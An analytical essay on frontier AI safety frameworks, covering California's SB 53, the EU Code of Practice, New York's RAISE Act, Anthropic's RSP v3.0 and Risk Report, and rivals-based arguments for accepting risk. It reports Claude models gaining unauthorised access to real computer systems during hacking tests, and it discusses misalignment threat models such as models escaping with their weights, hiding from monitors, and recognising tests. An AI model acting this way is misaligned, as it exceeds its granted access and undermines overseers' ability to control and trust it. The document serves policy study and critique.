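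The numbers specify the size of the harm, but only the words "foreseeable and material" address its probability, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of 51 deaths may or may not be material. Oddly, the single-incident rule would exclude a model's contribution to ten separate attacks that each killed or injured 40 people, 400 in total, but would count its contribution to one attack with 51 victims.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. They must also report serious safety incidents, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The law does not forbid a developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

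Some companies now have two definitions of disaster, their own and a legal one. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its scaling policy for threats to human existence or the stability of global systems, and deals with California's definition in a separate document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

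The two OpenAI documents show how loosely a threshold can be tied to the harm it is meant to prevent. Severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries in the Preparedness Framework, while in the governance framework it includes incidents that kill more than 50 people. Yet the governance framework's second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons are worded almost exactly like the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from a tolerated risk, such a large change in the size of the harm should have moved at least one of them, unless the tolerated probability had also changed.

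### Europe's tiers and margins

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Meta declined to sign the code but is still subject to the Act. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

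Companies that follow the code must set acceptance criteria for each risk, normally by defining risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, though companies may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the company's model has reached. OpenAI, which has three tiers for cyberattacks, would have to define a fourth if one of its models reached the third.

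The code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that users circumvent and other sources of error. The margin works like the safety buffer below a trigger, and the code does not specify its size. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, leaves many entries for companies to fill in, including their estimates of when they will reach higher tiers.

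A company may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This requirement goes further than SB 53 because release depends on a judgement about risk as well as on disclosure. The company still makes that judgement first, using criteria it has chosen. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, which is one way to apply a margin, but it doesn't publish the size of its margins. It describes its weapons tiers as a system that "quantifies" abilities, but they contain no score or probability.

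Regulators may know more than the public does. OpenAI calls its document a publicly available summary of its safety and security framework, and under the code, signatories give the EU's AI Office fuller information. The numbers missing from xAI's June framework could therefore be in a document that only regulators can read, which would let officials, but not users, check whether xAI had stayed within its limits.

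### New York's abandoned ban

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill, the RAISE Act, that would have gone further than either of these. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that removed the ban and brought the Act closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

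The ban would have required courts to decide whether the risk was reasonable, much as they do in negligence cases. It would also have let the state act before anyone was hurt. Developers could fairly have complained that "unreasonable" gave them little warning of where the line was. Under the amended law, the main question is whether a developer published its rules and kept to them, which is easier to answer but depends on what the developer chose to promise.

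A company that must follow its own framework has an incentive to promise little. A limit of 1 in 20 exposes it to a penalty whenever a test shows 1 in 15, while the word "acceptable" exposes it to much less. There is no evidence that this is why xAI dropped its numbers, but a company's lawyers would have had reason to welcome the change. The EU code's requirement for measurable tiers counters this incentive if regulators insist on real measurements.

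### What an outsider could check

Some promises need only a calendar to verify, and for others even full access to a company's records would not settle the matter.

| Promise | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | The publication dates |
| Anthropic shows each unredacted report to at least 200 employees | Internal records |
| xAI keeps lying on MASK below 1 in 2 (dropped in 2026) | The public test and access to the model |
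| xAI answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions (dropped in 2026) | The company's private question set |
| OpenAI halts development if models improve five times as fast as in 2024 | Internal records and agreement on what counts as equivalent progress |
| Google DeepMind reduces remaining risk to an "acceptable level" | Agreement on how much risk is acceptable |

The easiest promises to check are mostly about procedure. Anthropic will commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Outside experts must review the substance of a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for such a review at other times. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but can't stop a release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s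 RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

Outsiders can also grade the documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and finance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly for relatively strong transparency, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such grades usefully reward companies for explaining themselves, but a better explanation doesn't necessarily mean a less dangerous model.

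Companies could make their wording easier to check without publishing dangerous details. OpenAI could give its indicative thresholds to an auditor before each round of tests, and Google DeepMind could do the same with its alert thresholds. The auditor would then know whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the company had moved it afterwards. Anthropic suggests going further, saying it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

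## A line fixed in advance or a judgement made at the time

An auditor can report that a company has moved a threshold only if the company fixed one beforehand. Anthropic's first framework set such thresholds and implied a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Since February 2026 the company has relied much more on judging the risk from its models as they arrive and publishing its reasons. Because Anthropic has tried both approaches and explained why it switched, its experience is a useful test of whether developers should bind themselves in advance.

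### Why fix the line first

The pressure to release a model is greatest just after a bad test result. By then the company has paid for the training run and customers are waiting, but the harm is still hypothetical. Even honest managers can make the wrong decision if they find each reassuring argument a little more convincing than they would have a year earlier. People who set the threshold before they know which model it will delay have less reason to favour release.

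The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen without a line fixed in advance. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching if the seals in the rocket joints were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints, and one of its managers objected that the engineers were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. If NASA had adopted the same limit a year earlier, the managers would have had to justify breaking it, rather than the engineers having to justify a new rule.

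A fixed line also gives outsiders something to check. Anyone who knew that the hypothetical company Dogwood had set its trigger at 60 could object when it moved the trigger to 70. If Dogwood had promised only to use good judgement, it could have released a model that passed 60 without visibly changing its policy. A fixed line guards against gradual increases in risk too. A company that compares each model only with the previous one may accept a small increase every time, and ten increases of 20 per cent multiply the risk by more than six.

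### Why wait for the evidence

People who set a line early know less about what they are regulating than people who decide later. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. Within two and a half years they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. The company had described the safeguards for its third safety level in detail but left the fourth and later levels largely blank, because it didn't yet know what models at those levels would be able to do.

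Tests also go out of date. When announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

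A developer that must act at a score of 60 also has a reason to prefer training methods, test conditions and scoring rules that produce a 59. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI write that under its old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. If the consequence is fixed but deciding whether a model has crossed the line takes judgement, commercial pressure affects that judgement rather than the choice of response.

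Even an honestly obtained score leaves out evidence. In the worked example, a model that scores in the 50s has a 1.6 per cent chance of being dangerous, and one in the 60s has an 8.1 per cent chance. Suppose a model scores 58, but a red team gets it to rescue a novice's failed experiment, a result five times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. Its chance of being dangerous rises to about 7 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe to 0.73 per cent. Suppose another model scores 61, but follow-up tests give a result five times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. Its risk of catastrophe falls to 0.17 per cent, below the limit of 0.2 per cent. A company that looked only at the scores would release the first model and hold back the second.

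### From a pause to a published argument

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In 2023 it also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Anthropic had dropped the second promise by March 2025, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

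The commitment always had exceptions. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, although the condition appeared only in a footnote.

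Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned several stronger planned ones, such as security against theft by states, into industry-wide recommendations. Under the old policy, it started from strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will add to them if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. In place of the pause, it promised to publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "not hard commitments" but will publicly grade itself on.

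Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected to persuade other companies and governments to act by showing that a model had crossed a threshold, but its models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them. It took precautions in such cases, but it could not argue strongly that others should do the same while it was itself uncertain. Governments had also moved slowly. One company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, since the research organisation RAND reported that its highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that pausing while less careful rivals continued could make the world less safe, although it said this situation had not yet arisen.

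Anthropic considered defining the later safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply but, to its credit, rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Its account of what went well, however, is also evidence for fixed lines. The third safety level had a described threshold and detailed safeguards, and the need to meet it led the company to build better filters against weapons requests, which it switched on in May 2025. The levels that caused trouble were the ones it had left blank. But the company could meet the third level without losing its position in the market, so that success doesn't show it would have kept a promise that meant losing that position.

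Williams and Freund initially reacted badly to version 3.0 but later viewed it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could either keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last option, partly because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. They still expected the change to make releases with unacceptable risk more likely. A pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps prompted regulation, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk and justifies the release would attract less attention. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

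Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of the pause commitment because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever keep it. But even an unreliable promise can be worth having. If a company has a one in five chance of keeping a promise to pause, the promise still prevents a fifth of the releases it forbids. The danger is that people treat the promise as certain and neglect other protections.

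Critics of version 3.0 report that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people made career decisions on that understanding. Defenders reply that everyone should have expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change, and that few critics have identified who promised what to whom. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. The critics have the stronger argument. When a company says it may revise a policy, people can expect new tests and better safeguards, but not the removal of the commitment to pause, which made the tests matter. Someone who joined Anthropic because of that commitment has lost what they relied on, even if the footnote allowed the change.

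The timing is harder to judge. Anthropic stressed that it was changing the policy before its models reached the higher levels, which is better than what Dogwood did. But its models were close to one of the old thresholds, the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In February 2026, Anthropic called its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 against that threshold difficult and subjective. Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, the doubling of AI progress.

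### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, shows how the new approach works. It covers the period up to 15 July and considers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section covers the risk that a model will use its access inside an organisation to do lasting damage, for example by corrupting the training data of its successors or escaping with its own weights. That section deals mainly with two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2.

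Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances ("context-dependent"). For each part, it reasons from the same product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

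It then argues for eight claims.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment exists unnoticed | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, unknown, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
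| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The company has considered enough routes to harm | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

Words such as "unlikely" are hard to multiply reliably because people attach different probabilities to them. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The United Nations' climate panel avoids some of this confusion by publishing a scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10 per cent.

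Because of this range, people who agree on every word in the table could disagree about whether to release the model. Suppose that "somewhat likely" in Claim 6 means 60 per cent, and that a pervasively misaligned model would cause a catastrophe one time in ten if nothing stopped it. If "very unlikely" in Claim 3 means 10 per cent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.4 per cent, which is twice the limit in the worked example. If it means 1 in 1,000, the risk is 0.004 per cent, a fiftieth of the limit.

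The claims also depend on each other. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It rates pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence alone, and "very unlikely" on all of them together. Combining them this way is reasonable if the lines of evidence are independent, but most of them assume Claim 1, that a misaligned model could not hide. If a model could hide well enough to pass every check, more checks would add little because they would miss the same dangerous models.

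The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts several of the claims, including Claim 1 for present models, but rejects Claim 6. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists and the company doesn't know about it, the checks have already failed, so there is less reason to expect safeguards to catch the harm. If the safeguards had a 10 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe instead of 60, the higher of the two estimates above would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent.

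Recent incidents bear on how well Anthropic notices misbehaviour by its models. In July, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic found these cases only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the first search missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

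These incidents provide little evidence about Claim 1, since the transcripts recorded what the models did. They are more troubling for Claim 5, which Anthropic supports partly by arguing that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe and that monitoring would catch at least one of them. A developer can still correct a training method if a search finds an incident seven months later, but by then it is too late to prevent irreversible harm.

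Anthropic did raise its overall rating of the risk from misalignment. It called the risk "very low" in February and, for its Mythos Preview model, "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April. In August it changed the rating to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account, the company thought its claims supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz also notes that Claim 8 ruled out "very low" anyway, since a total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

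It is hard to tell what finding would have changed a decision. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly despite the higher rating. The company did not plan to release Model 2, but Mowshowitz could think of innocent reasons, such as the model being specialised for internal work. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Readers would benefit more from knowing how often a model would have to recognise a test before the rating became "moderate", and what the company would then stop doing.

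The section on automated research comes closer to answering that question because it sets a specific line, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic found that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the work was moving twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Deciding whether the line had been crossed still required judgement, but because the line was numerical, METR could disagree with Anthropic about something definite.

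A judgement made at the time also depends on what the company then believes. Anthropic had run filters since May 2025 to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the August report revealed that the filters had not covered contractor traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. The company revised its February verdict for the worse. Publishing regular reports led it to correct the mistake in public, which is an advantage of the new policy. But a rule that the filters must cover all traffic, with a monthly check, could have exposed the gap much sooner.

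### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Before version 3.0, Collman and colleagues wrote an essay about five frameworks that still relied mainly on thresholds. They accused the companies of listing the dangers they could foresee and treating everything else as safe. The companies wrote about safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, but they could only mean models that their own tests had identified as posing them. This wording hides the possibility that a test missed a risk, or that nobody thought to write the test.

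In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no threat posing a substantial risk, but it also said that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues objected that not understanding a danger is no reason to leave it out of the total risk. They would have accepted an argument that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage.

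Their remedy is to publish numbers for the total risk, the reliability of safeguards, the rates of false alarms and missed dangers, and the residual risk a company will accept, with an explanation of each. They answer the objection that critics would attack the numbers by saying that this is the point of publishing them. They expect honest figures to show that continued scaling is reckless. A reader who doubts that conclusion can still accept the method, because well-reasoned low estimates would support the companies.

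Fixed lines and case-by-case judgement can both miss dangers that nobody listed. A threshold for biological weapons does nothing about a danger that isn't on the list, and Claim 7 in the August report is that considering eight routes to harm is enough. Mowshowitz objects that a company's defences against the eight dangers it planned for are a poor guide to how it would handle a ninth.

A company can count its past surprises to help estimate the risk from dangers it hasn't identified. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off for some traffic and that its models had entered real computer systems. Neither discovery involved a catastrophe, but a company that makes two such discoveries in six months should expect more and allow for them in its estimate. The allowance would be rough, but omitting it treats the risk from unknown dangers as zero.

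### Defaults, reviewers and dates for revision

A developer can combine a fixed line with judgement by making the promised response the default once the line is crossed, and allowing an exception only if someone with authority gives written reasons. British companies have worked under a similar principle, "comply or explain", since the Cadbury report on corporate governance in 1992. They must follow the governance code or tell shareholders why they have not.

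The value of an override depends on the people who use it. In the worked example, 124 of every 1,000 models score in the 60s, and 10 of these are dangerous. If managers override the trigger for 80 per cent of the safe models and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, about 1.1 per cent of the models they release are dangerous, and the average risk is 0.11 per cent, which is within the limit. If they still release 80 per cent of the safe models but pressure leads them to release 40 per cent of the dangerous ones, the average risk is 0.42 per cent, about twice the limit. To stay within the limit, they have to be at least 4.3 times as likely to release a safe model as a dangerous one.

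That is a demanding standard for people who stand to gain from a release. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because they will find rationalisations as a release approaches. He would let a company loosen a rule on good evidence, but only if it set a much higher bar for changes made while a model awaits release. Someone outside the team that built the model should have to approve any override. The company should write down its reasons before the release, including the evidence that would reverse the decision.

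Anthropic found it so hard to judge whether a model could do a junior researcher's job that it adopted a default with Opus 4.6. It promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and each report would meet the standard for models that had crossed the old threshold. This worked well because a false alarm meant only writing an unnecessary report. A company will be slower to accept a default that delays it by three months, so defaults are easiest to adopt for safeguards it can add quickly and remove later.

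Outside reviewers can check both the measurement and the reasons for an override. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage in October 2025 and agreed that the risk was low, but thought Claude Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the company's tests would not reveal. Anthropic supplied an unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6. METR found that the company had generally presented the evidence clearly but should analyse some of it further.

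The terms of a review affect how far readers can trust a favourable verdict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. But when a company has a veto, readers who see only favourable reviews can't know whether it has suppressed others. For the November review of automated research, METR had extensive private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything, which largely solves that problem.

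Timing remains a weakness, because METR published that review almost four months after the date to which its findings applied. The review came too late to influence decisions about the models Anthropic was using in July, though it could improve the next report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so when the report came out. A company could let reviewers see the evidence before a release and publish their opinion on the day of the release, even if they had no power to stop it.

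Thresholds will still need to change as knowledge improves, and a timetable would make it harder to change them for convenience. A developer could revise its thresholds twice a year and apply the new ones only to models it had not yet tested. If it urgently needed to tighten a threshold, it could do so immediately. Anthropic already says it will try not to weaken the goals in its roadmap simply because it can't achieve them, and it could adopt the same rule for its thresholds.

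After each revision, the company could also publish one round of results under both the old and new definitions. The August report describes changes to two thresholds, and Mowshowitz worries that the new definition for novel biological weapons is too narrow, because it considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts. With both sets of results, readers could see whether the change had affected any model. If Anthropic had done this in February, it would have had to say whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, even though the answer no longer had the same consequence.

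## Accepting a risk because rivals impose it too

One of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause was that a company that stops alone may leave development to less careful rivals. Almost any developer with a competitor can make the same argument when its model exceeds a limit. How convincing the argument sounds depends on which risk the developer measures.

### Five developers and one attacker

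A model's absolute risk is the total risk it poses with its safeguards in place, and its marginal risk is what it adds to the risk from other available models and tools. Suppose each year has a 1 per cent chance of producing a group that could cause a catastrophe with an AI model's help. Five developers offer equally capable models, and the group has a 60 per cent chance of getting past each developer's safeguards, independently of the others. If n developers release their models, the yearly risk is 1% × (1 − 0.4ⁿ).

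| Developers that have released | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600% | 0.600 points |
| 2 | 0.840% | 0.240 points |
| 3 | 0.936% | 0.096 points |
| 4 | 0.974% | 0.038 points |
| 5 | 0.990% | 0.015 points |

Each model alone would pose a risk of 0.6 per cent, three times the 0.2 per cent limit in the worked example. With the other four on the market, each adds only 0.015 percentage points, about a thirteenth of the limit. The five marginal risks sum to less than 0.08 per cent, while the total risk is 0.99 per cent. The developers' marginal figures omit more than nine-tenths of the total risk because each developer treats the other four models as part of the background.

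Now suppose every developer follows the rule that it may offer a model only if doing so adds no more than 0.2 points to the risk that others already impose. If nobody has released a model, the first would add 0.6 points, so all five hold back. If all five have released, each can truthfully report that it adds 0.015 points, so nobody withdraws. The same rule can therefore lead to no risk or to a total risk five times the limit, depending on whether the developers have already released their models.

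Accidents are different, because each developer could lose control of its own model whatever the others do. If five developers each had a separate 0.19 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe this way, each would be within the limit, but the total risk would be about 0.95 per cent. If one company paused, the total would fall by about a fifth.

### The argument for going ahead

The competition argument has three premises: rivals will release dangerous models anyway, one company's pause would barely lower the total risk, and having a careful company at the front makes the outcome safer. Anthropic supports the third premise in its scaling policy, warning that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

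A rival that would impose the same risk anyway would usually do so later. If the first developer's model adds a risk of 0.6 per cent a year and its nearest rival is six months behind, releasing now adds about 0.3 per cent that the world would otherwise have avoided. The rival's progress may also depend on the leader's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, points out that slower progress in the United States would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

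Predictions that rivals will race can also be self-fulfilling, since each company expects the others to race partly because they expect it to race. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the American government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. Many people inside the rival companies evidently want the option to slow down together, but this doesn't show that they would follow a company that stopped alone. When OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do so, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This episode proves little, though, because Anthropic may not have had the problem that OpenAI stopped to fix.

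How much a pause lowers the total risk depends on the danger. An attacker refused by one company can try another, so a pause by one company may do very little to prevent misuse. It does much more to prevent accidents. A company can't justify the risk of losing control of its own model by pointing out that terrorists could use other models.

Having a careful company at the front could bring a real benefit, and even a small one could offset the risk that company adds. In the example, the fifth developer raises the total risk from 0.974 to 0.990 per cent. If it shared safety research that cut everyone's risk by 1.6 per cent of its current level, its presence would do no net harm. But if its competition led everyone to cut corners and raised the risk by the same proportion, it would do twice the harm shown in the table. Nobody can measure effects that small, so a company can easily believe whichever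 estimate suits it, and any company can regard itself as the careful one.

The most serious objection is that all five developers can use the argument at once. Each can accept every premise in good faith, and together they produce the risk that each calls unavoidable. Anthropic rightly describes this as a "collective action problem", but that diagnosis supports a joint limit at least as well as it supports going ahead alone.

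### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his cases is a scientist who thinks nobody should develop chemical and biological weapons but takes a job developing them because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover found this reasoning puzzling because it has force in some situations and looks like an evasion in others.

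In Glover's best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover answered that a harm too small to notice still counts as a share of the total. This answer works well for five developers that each run a separate risk of an accident, but less well for misuse, where the fifth developer's contribution is tiny if the other four stay in the market.

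Derek Parfit addressed that problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, given what the other did. If only the difference each act made counted, neither would have done wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On this view, if five developers together create an intolerable risk, none of them can escape blame by arguing that it added little to the risk from the other four.

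Parfit also described a case in which someone else's wrongdoing does change what a person may do. A poisoner tricks a victim into drinking poison that will soon cause a painful death. A bystander can save another person's life only by an act that will also kill the victim, immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the bystander should act. The poisoner alone is responsible for the death, because the bystander would not have killed the victim if there had been no poison.

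A developer is in the bystander's position only if its rivals have already made the danger unavoidable, its own release does enough good to outweigh the danger it adds, and it would have held back if its rivals had. The last condition is hard to prove after the fact, but a developer can provide some evidence in advance by promising to stop if its rivals do.

### The clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of ability if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability of that kind without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises this as "we may adjust our requirements", but the full clause sets conditions. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and the change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must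 also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

These conditions rule out a secret change or a response to mere rumour, but they still allow a gradual decline across the industry. Suppose attackers can get round each of the five developers' safeguards one time in ten, for a total yearly risk of 0.41 per cent. One careless developer lets its failure rate rise to 60 per cent, which raises the total to 0.74 per cent. The other four then weaken their safeguards in turn, to failure rates of 59, 58, 57 and 56 per cent. Each still has stronger safeguards than the developers that weakened theirs earlier, and none of these four steps adds more than 0.15 percentage points, but the total reaches 0.99 per cent.

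*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus both spoke of a race to the bottom when OpenAI published the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favourable. It doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival but values the promise to admit the change publicly. That is a fair defence, because a company without such a clause might lower its standards and say nothing.

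OpenAI can also take rivals into account without announcing anything. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If other companies have already released dangerous models, the group may find it easier to call a given set of safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to meet any of the conditions for a formal adjustment.

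Anthropic's commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A six-month lead can therefore result in a delay of less than six months.

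If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety, it also promises to match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does. This commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless, so in a close race with four careful developers and one careless one, neither promise to delay applies. The competition argument describes this situation, in which Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

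Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it believes they add little to the risk rivals already impose. If it considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules and the required approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust make the argument harder to use casually, but they don't limit the total risk Anthropic may accept by using it.

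### Common practice as a defence

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tug owners liable for coal barges lost in a gale because their tugs had no working radios to receive the storm warnings, even though few tugs carried one. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

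An AI developer therefore can't prove that it took enough care by showing that its safeguards were normal for the industry. The competition argument, however, depends on the claim that a developer's filter may protect nobody if attackers switch to a rival's model. Hand did not have to consider this possibility, because a radio would have protected the *Hooper*'s barges whatever other tugs carried.

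The law of causation has dealt with a similar excuse. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), a fire started by a locomotive joined another fire of unknown origin and destroyed a man's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still held the railway liable, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other. It would have excused the railway if the other fire had been natural and large enough. On that reasoning, a rival's model is a poor excuse for a company to impose the same risk, because the rival is another possible wrongdoer, not a natural cause.

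### Justification or explanation

Recklessness requires an unjustified risk, and a rival's conduct sometimes changes the reasons for and against a release. Suppose criminals are using a rival's model to break into hospital networks, and a developer gives hospitals a similar model so that they can find the flaws first. The rival's conduct has made the developer's release more useful and reduced the danger it adds, so a risk that was unjustified last year might be justified now.

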